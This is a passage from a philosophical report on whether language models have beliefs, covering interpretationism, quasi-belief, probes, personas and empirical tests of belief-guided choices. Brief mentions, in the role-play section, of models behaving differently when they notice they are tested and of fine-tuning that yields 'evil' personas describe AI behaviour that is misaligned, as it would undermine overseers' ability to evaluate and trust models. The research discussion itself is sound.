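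The instrumentalist's best answer to the tie between Brown and Jones is that accurate beliefs serve nearly any set of goals, as Kornblith and Willoughby argue. Whether Ella wants peace of mind or health, she needs to know when the shops are open and which bus to catch. Suppose she definitely has a reason if every equally good interpretation gives her one. Then she definitely has reason to follow the evidence on most subjects, and the tie matters only for a few questions, such as how reliable the clinic is. For those, the instrumentalist can accept that there is no fact about whether she has such a reason, just as Dennett accepts that there is no fact about some beliefs. This may seem wrong because the evidence about the tests looks equally strong whatever Ella wants, but Nancy and Max already raised that objection against Cowie, and the tie adds little to it.

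Papineau offers a different solution. He thinks that people ought to pursue a valuable end whether or not they have adopted it as a goal. If Ella's health is valuable for her whatever she wants, then on both interpretations she may have a reason to believe the evidence. Cowie can say something similar, since he allows reasons to depend on goals that a person *should* have. But someone then has to explain what makes Ella's health valuable, and successful predictions about her won't explain that.

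### The interpreter's own beliefs

Another difficulty for someone who holds both views concerns the person making the predictions. No source sets it out in this form, so the steps are this report's own:

1. Jay's friend is justified in saying that he believes Sally is coming because saying so is useful for predicting him.
2. To judge that it is useful, she must believe that such predictions have come true and will continue to do so.
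3. She holds this belief on the basis of evidence, so it is justified only if the evidence gives her a reason for it.
4. If that reason comes from the usefulness of following evidence, she first needs grounds for thinking that following evidence is useful.
5. Those grounds are more evidence, and the same question arises about them.

It may seem to follow that some epistemic norm must govern the friend before she can call anything useful, and that this norm's authority can't come from usefulness.

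An instrumentalist should reject step 4. On Cowie's theory, the friend has a reason to follow the evidence if doing so is useful, even if she doesn't know that it is, just as Willoughby's young chess player has a reason to castle before he has heard of castling. To prove that following the evidence is useful, she would have to rely on evidence. But this is not a special weakness of instrumentalism because, as Berker pointed out in his discussion of Street, nobody can defend their most basic way of reasoning without using it.

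The answer succeeds, but it limits what prediction can do. The friend must respond to evidence before she can notice that treating Jay as a believer works. She couldn't have acquired the habit of responding to evidence by observing its success, because she would have needed the habit to learn from the observation. According to Papineau, evolution gave people this habit because the habit generally led to successful action. That would explain how they got it, and Cowie's theory could still explain why they ought to keep it.

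Dennett's theory faces no similar regress about whether the friend herself is a believer, because she only has to be predictable, whether or not anyone predicts her. The commitment account is more vulnerable because it makes Jay's commitments depend on the attitudes of people who hold him to them. If those attitudes are also commitments, they depend on the attitudes of still more people. Zawidzki suggests understanding these attitudes as something like the reactions Peter Strawson described, such as resentment. This would stop the regress only if people could resent one another without already having beliefs, but resentment usually involves believing that somebody has done something wrong.

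## Whether a predictable language model is a believer

Dennett's theory requires only that a believer be predictable as a rational agent, so a machine could qualify. The most likely candidates today are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes some text and gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It writes an answer by repeatedly adding a likely one. Developers first train it on a vast amount of human writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives a higher probability to the words that came next in that writing. People or other AI systems then rate its answers, and developers adjust the weights again to make highly rated answers more likely.

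Training a language model to predict the next word leaves open whether it has beliefs. Some critics think that a system that only predicts the next word can't really know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, and people came to track the truth about many things partly because that helped. Similarly, a model might predict the next word of a physics textbook better if something in it kept track of physics.

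### A new name for Robespierre

One argument that language models have beliefs starts from bibliotechnism, the most developed view on which they don't. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give this name to the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that language models are a cultural technology, like libraries and printing presses. On this view, everything a model writes gets its meaning second-hand, just as a photocopied page of a biography refers to Shakespeare only because the biographer did.

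Bibliotechnists can explain how models write meaningful sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a simple program that swaps the names in a sentence for others from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The name gets its meaning from people's earlier uses, and the sentence gets its structure from the original. A modern model does something similar on a much larger scale. It produces intelligible text because its training text was intelligible, and if it had been trained on gibberish, it would presumably produce gibberish.

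New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably no one in the training data had used it for him. Lederman and Mahowald also propose a test in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes it using those names, so that even the things named would be new. They expected models to succeed, but did not measure how reliably they do.

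A bibliotechnist can still look for a human being whose intentions give the new name its meaning. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities.

| Whose intentions? | Their objection |
|---|---|
| People who rated answers in training | Models without this training could probably do the task too |
| The developers | If one team built a model as a chatbot and another built the same model to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if only the chatbot's text had meaning |
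| The user | The name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had happened to generate the request |
| The reader | Readers would understand the same words if the wind blew them into the sand, but those words would mean nothing |

They think the appeal to readers is the most promising, and offer only a preliminary objection to it. But it is much simpler to say that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, and this also predicts how the model would answer further questions, such as where Starlight died.

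Interpretationists such as Dennett ascribe beliefs to a system when doing so explains its behaviour well. For Lederman and Mahowald, an explanation does this, roughly, if it is simple enough and makes accurate enough predictions across a wide enough range of possible circumstances. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is about as simple as citing gravity, but it would predict badly in other situations. If Lederman and Mahowald's account of the new name passes this test, interpretationists should count that as evidence that the model has beliefs and intentions.

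They don't claim to have shown that interpretationism is true, only that anyone who gives it some chance should become more confident that models have beliefs. Suppose you give interpretationism a probability of 0.3. Before learning about the new names, you thought that models probably had beliefs with a chance of 0.4 if interpretationism is true and 0.1 if it is false. If the new names raise the 0.4 to 0.8 and change nothing else, your overall confidence rises from

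0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19

to

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

With these illustrative numbers, even perfect evidence of this kind could not raise your confidence above 0.37 unless it also made you more confident in interpretationism.

Interpretationists also have to say what counts as good enough prediction. Goldstein and Lederman apply interpretationism to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). On their approach, as Beckmann and Butlin describe it in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the best interpretation uses a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, and we should judge it by its accuracy, power and ease of use.

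DeVita objects that interpretationism ascribes too much, and it might do so here. We could predict ChatGPT's output about Marion Starlight equally well by saying that it continues the text as someone playing this game would. This means working out what a player would believe and intend, but we ascribe those attitudes to an imaginary player, not to the model.

An interpretationist can answer that we could say the same of Jay. If Jay always behaves as someone who believes that Sally is coming would, the interpretationist will say that he simply believes it. The two descriptions compete only if they lead to different predictions, as they sometimes do for language models. A slightly different request may produce text suited to a different player, which we would not expect if the model had firm beliefs and intentions of its own.

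### From answering questions to having beliefs

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever want to avoid relying on any theory of belief. According to Goldstein and Levinstein's summary in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), their *Going Whole Hog* (2025) argues directly from what models do, such as answering questions and making suggestions. On this view, something that answers your question about train times knows when the trains leave, and whatever knows this also believes it. Making a suggestion likewise seems to involve an intention. The title refers to the conclusion that models have the full range of cognitive states, not just a few simple ones.

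The connections between these states are plausible, so the argument depends on whether models literally answer questions. Lederman and Mahowald mention a very precise thermometer that shows a temperature nobody has ever thought about. We say that it tells us the temperature, but nobody concludes that it knows how warm the room is. If "answering" just means producing text that people can use as an answer, it doesn't imply knowledge. If it means more, a sceptic will deny that models do it. Cappelen and Dever have a good reply, which is that the sceptic bears the burden of proof because a chatbot, unlike a thermometer, can also clarify its answer, correct it and explain it to a child. But this reply appeals to how well "answering" fits the rest of the chatbot's behaviour, which brings them closer to interpretationism than they intend.

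Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the starting point in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*. If they are right, ChatGPT has never answered anyone's question, and "Marion Starlight" refers to no one. A common argument for this view is that words mean something only if whoever produces them intends to communicate, and models have no such intentions. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that this argument assumes models lack these intentions, so it can't persuade people who think models have them.

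Having beliefs also doesn't require producing meaningful words. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who knows no French but reads French sentences aloud from a phonetic script. Philosophers can argue about whether her words mean anything, but she certainly has beliefs. If a model's outputs are meaningless, we can't treat them as sincere assertions, so we lose one kind of evidence for belief. An interpretationist can still treat them as behaviour and ask whether ascribing beliefs to the model helps predict which marks will appear on the screen.

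Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, tries to explain why chatbots are useful without attributing minds to them. He notes that trusting them may sometimes be better than trusting other people. On his view, we learn from a chatbot much as we learn from fiction. A reader can learn a lot about whaling from *Moby-Dick*, although its narrator never existed.

Fictionalism about chatbots is more secure than fictionalism about all belief, because it doesn't refute itself. People have beliefs and can pretend, so Mallory can say that they pretend the chatbot has something to tell them. But he then needs a difference between people and chatbots that makes talk of people's beliefs literal and talk of chatbots' beliefs pretence. Predictive success can't be that difference if people and chatbots are both predictable.

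### Quasi-belief

Someone who works with language models may want to talk about what a model believes before philosophers agree on whether models have beliefs. Suppose a chatbot is writing a program, and its user wants to know whether it will choose commands for Linux or Windows. It is natural to ask which operating system the chatbot believes the program is for. If a colleague objects that models don't have beliefs, the conversation turns to the philosophy of mind and the practical question goes unanswered.

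Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, suggests the term "quasi-belief" for such cases. A system quasi-believes a proposition if, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation, its behaviour allows us to interpret it as believing that proposition. Quasi-desires work the same way. An interpretationist would offer the same definition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers offers it only as the meaning of a new word. Models are inconsistent about some subjects, and he says they lack quasi-beliefs there, but he thinks they are consistent enough elsewhere to have many.

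Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this puts off the question of whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief, which philosophers must eventually answer. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used simple rules to turn people's remarks into questions, could count as quasi-desiring to know more about the person typing. Yet the difference between ELIZA and a modern model doesn't feel like one of degree.

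The example of ELIZA is less of a problem than it seems. Bennett would not let us ascribe desires to a system when a short list of rules explains its behaviour just as well. Chalmers could add this restriction to his requirements for an appropriate scheme, and ELIZA would then have no quasi-desires either.

Congdon's general complaint is more serious. The word "quasi-belief" does settle something, since it lets people agree on a forecast about the Linux program while they disagree about minds. Of the four claims about Jay, it secures the claim that belief-talk is worth using but leaves open whether that talk is true. For Dennett, nothing more needs settling, because a system with enough quasi-beliefs has beliefs. The question is postponed only for those who think belief requires something more, and they have to say what. People may also slip from saying that models have *at least* quasi-beliefs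 to saying that they have *only* quasi-beliefs, which denies that models have beliefs. The definition doesn't support that denial.

Schwitzgebel asks how we will decide that robots believe things. As a superficialist, he looks for the answer in their behaviour and conscious experience. If only behaviour matters, he says, robots and language models may soon have beliefs and perhaps already do. If conscious experience is also essential, the question could become much harder to answer, because it may become reasonable to wonder whether some advanced systems are conscious.

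On his account, there may not always be a hidden fact for Congdon's philosophers to discover. A system that behaves like a believer but feels nothing would fit only part of the stereotype for belief. Even if we knew everything relevant about it, we would still have to decide whether to say it has beliefs. The usefulness of saying so would then be a good reason to do it, since there would be no further fact to get wrong.

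### Looking inside

Many philosophers and computer scientists want to know what happens inside a language model before they decide whether it has beliefs. Unlike psychologists, researchers who study models can read every number in a model's internal activity, change some, see how the output changes, and start again from exactly the same state.

Herrmann and Levinstein think researchers should look inside partly because the usual ways of measuring belief don't work. One of these is to pay people for accurate forecasts. Someone announces a probability *x* for a claim, and receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. If her real degree of belief is *p*, her expected payment is

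*p*[1 − (1 − *x*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *x*²] = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*x* − *p*)².

The last term costs her money unless *x* equals *p*, so she does best by announcing her actual degree of belief. If it is 0.7, she expects 79 cents for announcing 0.7 and only 70 cents for claiming to be certain. A language model can't receive the money, and it isn't clear that it would care about money if it could.

Researchers can instead use a probe, a separate program used to look for information in a model's internal activity. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A probe given only the model's internal activity classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The model also played equally well in games that began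 with an opening the researchers had left out of its training, so it had not simply memorized games.

Goldstein and Levinstein use experiments like this to argue that models represent the world. They take conditions from several theories of representation and argue that models meet all of them. Depending on the theory, an inner state may have to carry information about something, help cause behaviour, take part in recognizable reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, or result from a process like natural selection. The causal condition is especially important because a probe might find information that the model never uses. Goldstein and Levinstein answer this worry with experiments in which changing the model's internal activity changed its output.

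A representation of a board is still not a belief about it. A person can picture a white piece on a square without believing that it is there. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for something in the model that marks claims as true or false, and set four standards for counting it as belief-like:

- **Accuracy.** The marks should generally be correct, at least where the model has had a chance to learn the facts. If they were as often wrong as right, they wouldn't be tracking the truth.
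- **Coherence.** The marks should fit together. If a claim gets a probability of 0.9, its negation should get 0.1 and not 0.4.
- **Uniformity.** Truth should have the same kind of mark on every subject, so that a probe developed on sentences about cities also works on sentences about chemistry.
- **Use.** The marks should help to determine what the model writes. If changing a mark made no difference to anything, it wouldn't be doing a belief's job.

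Each standard is a matter of degree, and none is enough alone. Suppose researchers train a probe on simple sentences, and all the false ones happen to contain the word "not". The probe might score perfectly by detecting that word. It would then label the true sentence "Paris is not in Spain" as false, which would show that it had found something other than truth.

These standards require more than Dennett does, but they are not a return to Fodor. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't require an inner representation of truth, and recommend looking for one because of the evidence available. They also say that a representation should be useful to the people studying the model as well as playing the right role inside it. If nothing in a model meets the standards, they think, describing the model as a believer would probably not be very useful. Usefulness therefore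 still helps to decide whether a model is a believer, though it is now the usefulness of a particular inner state. Goldstein and Levinstein, who discuss the standards, say the experiments have not yet shown whether models have such a state.

### Context and role-play

Part of the case for looking inside models has become weaker. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein could say that models don't plan far ahead, so their behaviour gives us little evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein later describe agents built on language models that carry out long programming tasks by dividing them into parts, writing code in several files, running tests and changing their plans when a test fails. An interpretationist would naturally say that such an agent believes a file contains an error and wants to remove it. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a similar example, an agent whose actions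 tend to bring about a successful Valentine's Day party, given what it has observed.

Goldstein and Levinstein think that having beliefs and desires requires stable dispositions to act as well as inner representations, and they are not sure that these agents have such dispositions. One reason for doubt is that the user sets the agent's goals, and another is that each session typically begins with no memory of earlier ones. Neither seems decisive, because an employee can adopt her manager's goals as her own, and a person with severe amnesia still believes things for as long as she remembers them. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that training produces shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt. If an agent's behaviour comes from many such tendencies, there may be no single set of desires that explains it.

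It is harder to ascribe beliefs to a language model than to an animal, mainly because the model may be playing a role. Someone studying monkeys can watch for months how they respond to different sights and sounds of leopards. A hidden loudspeaker may trick a monkey into believing that a leopard is near, but nobody suspects the monkey of playing a role. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that changing the context easily changes what a model believes, and that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

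Suppose a researcher tells a language model, "It is 1750 and you are a doctor," and then asks how to treat a fever. The model recommends bleeding the patient. We could say that the opening words changed the model's belief about medicine, that it still believes bleeding is harmful but is playing a role, or that it has no belief on the subject and produces whatever fits the prompt. All three explanations predict the same recommendation.

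With a human actor, we would stop the play and ask her what she believes. The researcher could likewise write that the story is over and a real child has a fever. If the model now recommends a doctor and plenty of fluids, this is some evidence that it was playing a part. But the new message is also a context, and the model may now be playing another role, that of a responsible assistant. We trust the actor's answer because we know a lot about how she behaves when nobody is directing her, whereas there is no obvious way to observe a language model without giving it text to continue.

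Smith, Chughtai and Nanda note that researchers can sometimes avoid deciding what a model believes. They can instead check whether it outputs something false, or whether its behaviour changes when they make it more obvious that it is being tested. This works for those questions, but it gives up what made belief-talk attractive, the ability to predict many kinds of behaviour from one ascription.

Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, and suggest two replies. One is that a model has a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its outputs vary because it often writes what it doesn't believe. This would explain the doctor case, but it could also explain almost anything. It is a serious hypothesis only if it predicts which outputs will vary, for example that they will change with the user's preferences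 but not with wording alone.

The other reply is that each session produces a different agent. An agent that plays chess with you on Tuesday may want to win and have no interest in the poem that another agent wrote for you on Monday. If each agent is consistent, we can predict it well. The instability then belongs to the model that produced both agents, and we were wrong to look for beliefs in the model.

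### Which thing has the beliefs?

Nobody asks this question about Jay, because Jay has one body and one set of beliefs. But a single language model may take part in thousands of conversations at once. If you tell it your dog is called Biscuit, it will use the name later in your conversation but not in anyone else's. So if we ascribe beliefs to the model as a whole, we have to say it both does and doesn't believe that your dog is called Biscuit.

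Beckmann and Butlin review the candidates that philosophers have proposed.

| Candidate for the believer | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The mathematical function that the design and weights define | It doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different ones |
| A physical instance | A particular piece of hardware running the model | One conversation may pass through several machines, and one machine may handle many conversations |
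| A virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware | A conversation may switch from one model to another |
| A thread | A series of virtual instances, each taking over the conversation from the last | One believer may be spread over different models |
| A persona | A character with its own typical outlook and behaviour | A model can produce many of them, some only briefly |

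Chalmers prefers to identify the interlocutor with a thread. He looks for something that actually processes what we type, lasts through the conversation, has coherent quasi-beliefs that match how it appears to us, and forms a single system. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors*, a forum post about his view, compares a thread to an online shopping cart, which keeps your purchases together and which people treat as real even though it may depend on computers around the world.

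Interpretationists can use prediction to choose which unit to count as the believer. Goldstein and Lederman, according to Beckmann and Butlin, deny that ascribing beliefs and desires to a whole model predicts its behaviour well enough. They look for smaller units whose behaviour we can predict by ascribing simple and coherent sets of attitudes, but warn against making the units too small. If every sentence had its own believer, no believer would contradict itself, but we couldn't use its beliefs to predict the next sentence. A conversation seems about the right size of unit for the belief about Biscuit.

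The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting partner in such a conversation is an illusion. A model runs once for each word it adds, and he argues that only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one run with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that he overlooks the intermediate results that the model stores for each word and uses again later. When Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, processes the next word, these stored results provide 64,000 links to the previous 100 words or pieces of words, and each link carries 128 numbers.

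These connections are richer than a transcript, but the same model could recompute the stored results from the transcript and weights. How much the connections matter therefore depends on the theory of belief. An inner-cause realist may care a lot that earlier states directly affect later ones. She also has a reason to prefer virtual instances to threads, as Beckmann and Butlin do, because a different model taking over the conversation would presumably have to start from the text. An interpretationist has no reason to care how the information is carried forward, as long as the replies still make sense.

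Beckmann and Butlin also think that earlier discussions paid too little attention to personas. On an older picture, a model is like an actor with an endless repertoire, whose characters are too short-lived to matter. More recently, researchers have stressed that training gives the model one main character, a helpful assistant, whose behaviour it predicts by default. Anthropic, which develops Claude, discusses on its Alignment Science Blog whether to think of AI systems as inflexible programs, aliens or something like digital humans, and observes that the last idea may seem the least intuitive.

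Experiments suggest that personas are more than a way of talking about models. When researchers further trained models on the narrow task of writing insecure computer code, the models began to behave like a broadly "evil" character in conversations unrelated to code. Beckmann and Butlin connect this with research on "persona vectors", patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. They think the believer could be a persona within one conversation or a persona that the same model produces across many, and that neither view is easy to dismiss.

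We could also describe the doctor of 1750 and the assistant as separate personas. The doctor then believes in bleeding patients and the assistant doesn't, so nobody has changed their mind or is pretending. But this makes believers rather easy to create. We can predict what Sherlock Holmes will do in the next chapter from what he believes, even though he doesn't exist. Holmes also has an author, whose own beliefs and aims explain much more than Holmes's do. It is not clear that a language model has anything corresponding to the author.

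Beckmann and Butlin accept that there may be no single correct answer to how many believers there are, and that different purposes may call for different ways of counting. Dennett allowed that two interpreters could describe Ella's beliefs differently and predict her equally well. Two interpreters of a language model might also disagree about the number of believers, because one counts conversations and the other counts characters. If they predict the model's outputs equally well, a follower of Dennett would have to say that no deeper fact makes one count correct and the other wrong.

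## Tests of how well belief predicts a language model's outputs

An interpretationist can explain the name "Marion Starlight" by ascribing beliefs and intentions to ChatGPT, but one good explanation doesn't show how well such ascriptions predict what a model will do next. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine language models many different questions about the same uncertain facts. They then checked whether a single number for each fact, read as the model's degree of belief in it, could predict the answers.

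The nine models were DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, three sizes of Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B), and two versions of GPT-5.6 called Luna and Terra. Stronger models were available by October 2026, so "the most capable models" below means the most capable of these nine.

### Sixteen questions about one fact

Each case gives the model some information and leaves one yes-or-no fact unknown. The cases come from three domains:

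- **Kidney disease.** The model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey, with details such as age, diabetes and blood pressure. The unknown fact is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf.** In this game, a few players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them and vote them out. The model reads the transcript of a game between AI systems, as one of the other players would have seen it. The unknown fact is whether a particular player is a werewolf.
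- **Survey experiments.** The model reads what social scientists showed to two groups of people. The unknown fact is whether the average result was higher in the first group.

There are 500 cases in each domain and 16 prompts about each case. In three prompts, the model judges how likely the fact is, by giving a number in one, choosing among five ranges in another, and choosing on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" in the third. The other 13 require a decision. One of these is a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient, vote against the player or prioritize one version of an experiment for a follow-up. The other 12 present the decision in three framings, with four versions of each. The first framing gives a cut-off, such as screening the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%, the second offers a bet, and the third specifies how much worse one kind of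 mistake is than the other.

Smolin and Wilder matched the framings so that the same cut-off is right in each. Suppose a bet wins *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. For someone whose degree of belief is *p*, the expected gain is

*pr* − (1 − *p*),

which is positive when *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). A bet that wins four points is therefore worth taking above 20%. The cut-off is also 20% if missing a case of the disease is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient.

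### From a degree of belief to a choice

Nobody can observe a model's degree of belief directly, so Smolin and Wilder treat it as a hidden number, *z*, between 0 and 1. Their main test has four steps:

1. Use about 80% of the cases to estimate how each kind of answer depends on *z*.
2. In each remaining case, hide a group of answers, such as all 13 decisions.
3. Infer *z* from the answers that are still visible.
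4. Use *z* to predict the hidden answers, and compare the predictions with what the model did.

They also run the test in the other direction, predicting the three likelihood answers from the 13 decisions.

The test would be worthless if answers could depend on *z* in any way, because one number can store any list of answers. Someone could write the 13 decisions as the digits of a decimal, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, such as 0.1011001110100. A rule that read off the digits would reproduce any set of decisions, however erratic, but the number would have nothing to do with belief. Smolin and Wilder therefore require that the chance of acting rise steadily with *z*. If a model screened patients when *z* was 0.1 or 0.3 but not when it was 0.2, *z* would not be a degree of belief.

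They take a more formal reason from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026). It concerns someone who chooses between two options when the world could be in either of two states, and who usually picks the option with the higher expected value but sometimes slips. As one state becomes more probable, the option that does better in that state gains expected value relative to the other, so she must become more likely to choose it.

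Smolin and Wilder also require that the probabilities a model reports equal *z* on average. Decisions alone would not determine the scale. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out that the same choice can fit different combinations of preferences and probabilities. For example, a model that decides to screen a patient might put the risk at 30% and use a cut-off of 20%, or put it at 10% and use a cut-off of 5%.

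In the main test, each of the 13 decisions has its own cut-off, which Smolin and Wilder estimate from the model's behaviour. To predict decisions of a kind that the estimates don't cover, they use a stricter equation that takes the cut-off from the prompt:

logit Pr(act) = *α* + *β*[logit *z* − logit *τ*]

The symbols mean the following:

- Pr(act) is the chance that the model acts, for example by screening the patient or accepting the bet.
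- *z* is the model's degree of belief in the unknown fact.
- *τ* (tau) is the cut-off that the prompt states or implies.
- logit *x* is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)]. It is 0 when *x* is one half, negative below that and positive above it.
- *β* (beta) is how sharply the choice responds to the gap between *z* and *τ*.
- *α* (alpha) is a general leaning towards acting, or against it if the number is negative.

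Suppose *α* = 0, *β* = 5 and *z* = 0.25. These values are invented. The odds for 0.25 are 1 to 3, so logit *z* is −1.099. At a cut-off of 20%, logit *τ* is −1.386, and the right-hand side of the equation is

5 × (−1.099 + 1.386) ≈ 1.44.

Converting this back to a probability gives 1/(1 + *e*^−1.44), or about 0.81. At a cut-off of 33.3%, logit *τ* is −0.693, the right-hand side is about −2.03, and the chance of acting is 0.12. The table gives the results for all four cut-offs in the study.

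| Cut-off in the prompt | Matching bet | A missed case is worse than a needless screening by a factor of | Chance of acting if *z* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Win 19 or lose 1 | 19 | 0.9999 |
| 10% | Win 9 or lose 1 | 9 | 0.996 |
| 20% | Win 4 or lose 1 | 4 | 0.81 |
| 33.3% | Win 2 or lose 1 | 2 | 0.12 |

With a *β* of 1, the last two chances would be 0.57 and 0.40, so the cut-off would hardly matter. With a *β* of 20, they would be 0.997 and 0.0003, and the model would almost never act on the wrong side of the cut-off.

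### How well the predictions did

Smolin and Wilder use two measures of success. The concordance index is how often the predictions give a higher chance of screening to a patient the model decided to screen than to one it did not. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect ranking scores 1. R² is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for.

For the most capable models, the concordance index was between 0.8 and 0.95 and R² was between 60% and 90%. The predictions were much worse for weaker models, whose choices still tended to rise with *z*, but weakly and erratically. Smolin and Wilder found no detectable difference when they gave each model two hidden numbers instead of one, or when they let choices rise with *z* along a more flexible curve.

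They then predicted decisions in framings and domains they had not used to estimate *α* and *β*. In the hardest version, they might estimate them from how a model handled cut-offs and bets about patients and survey experiments, then predict how it would vote in Werewolf when told the costs of each mistake. For the most capable models, the ranking of cases stayed nearly perfect and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. R² was lower for Werewolf when they inferred *z* only from the three likelihood answers. Weaker models were much harder to predict in new settings than in familiar ones.

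Asking a capable model for a probability is a good way to measure *z*. For the best models, the reported probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive success that Smolin and Wilder got by using all the other answers. The most capable models also came closest to the cut-offs in the prompts, whichever framing they received. Weaker models often needed a higher *z* to act when the prompt described the decision as a bet.

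The prompts tell the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and this reasoning can affect the answer. To measure this effect, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers also predicted other answers that followed the same reasoning better than they predicted answers that followed different reasoning. This gives interpretationists some reason to ascribe beliefs to a model in a particular conversation, and not only to the model as a whole.

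The study tests belief more thoroughly than desire. In 12 of the 13 decisions, the prompt specifies the cut-off to use, what the model can win or how bad each mistake would be. The model has to judge such things for itself only when it is simply asked whether to act. All the decisions are single choices between two options, and Smolin and Wilder leave longer tasks to future research.

### Models that bet against their own forecasts

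Other researchers have found large gaps between the confidence models express and how they act. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model how likely future events were, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then gave the model the market's probability for each event and $100 to bet with, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs.

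If a model thinks an event has a 60% chance and the market implies 25%, it should bet that the event will happen. No model bet on the right side more than 79% of the time in any version of the test, and in many versions the GPT models chose the wrong side more than half the time. GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed exactly the right bets on the toss of a fair coin, so the mistakes weren't due to a failure to understand betting.

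In another experiment, Pal and colleagues gave models trivia questions and a search tool to use only when unsure. Most models searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but for some, confidence and searching were almost unrelated. In a third, the researchers told models that their answers were wrong. The models were only moderately more willing to give up answers they had less confidence in. Models whose stated confidence was more accurate were hardly more consistent in what they did.

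In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues use a subtler test on medical cases. They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a condition, and separately ask it to diagnose the patient or defer. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has about the patient's condition, also knowing the diagnosis should not help predict whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model puts the risk at 30% for 100 different patients but diagnoses 20 of them with the disease. If those 20 are ill more often than the other 80, the diagnoses depended on information that the stated probability left out.

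This test covered four kinds of case and four systems: GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations failed, but often not by much. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by an average of about 15% for Llama and 5 or 6% for the other three systems, though for two of them the margin of error included zero. A second test checked whether choices rose with the stated probability. They clearly did in nine combinations, and in six the results were compatible with no steady rise. In the remaining one, Llama diagnosing children with fever, the choices violated the expected pattern.

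### Probabilities that don't fit together

Degrees of belief can also be inconsistent with one another. Suppose a model says that 40% of patients like this one smoke, and that the risk of a disease is 30% for smokers and 10% for everyone else. The risk for a patient who may or may not smoke should then be

0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18.

If the model's answer is 25%, its probabilities are inconsistent with each other. When Yamin and colleagues ran checks like this one, models typically did much worse than a simple statistical program trained on the real frequencies. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on these checks.

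*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that the probabilities a model gives in separate conversations often break the basic rules of probability, but that stronger models are mostly coherent within a single dialogue. If different conversations can lead a model to different beliefs, as the experiment with shared reasoning suggests, some of the incoherence between conversations is more like a disagreement between two people than like one person contradicting herself. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) also reports that larger models pass checks on the consistency of their beliefs more often.

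Another kind of coherence concerns how beliefs change. Bayes' rule states how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of having a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of people who have it and 30% of people who don't. After a positive result, the probability should be

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43.

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some produced updates close to those Bayes' rule requires, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb learned in training. The rules of thumb often led to better results on practical tasks. The researchers conclude that the models' assumptions about the world are partly wrong.

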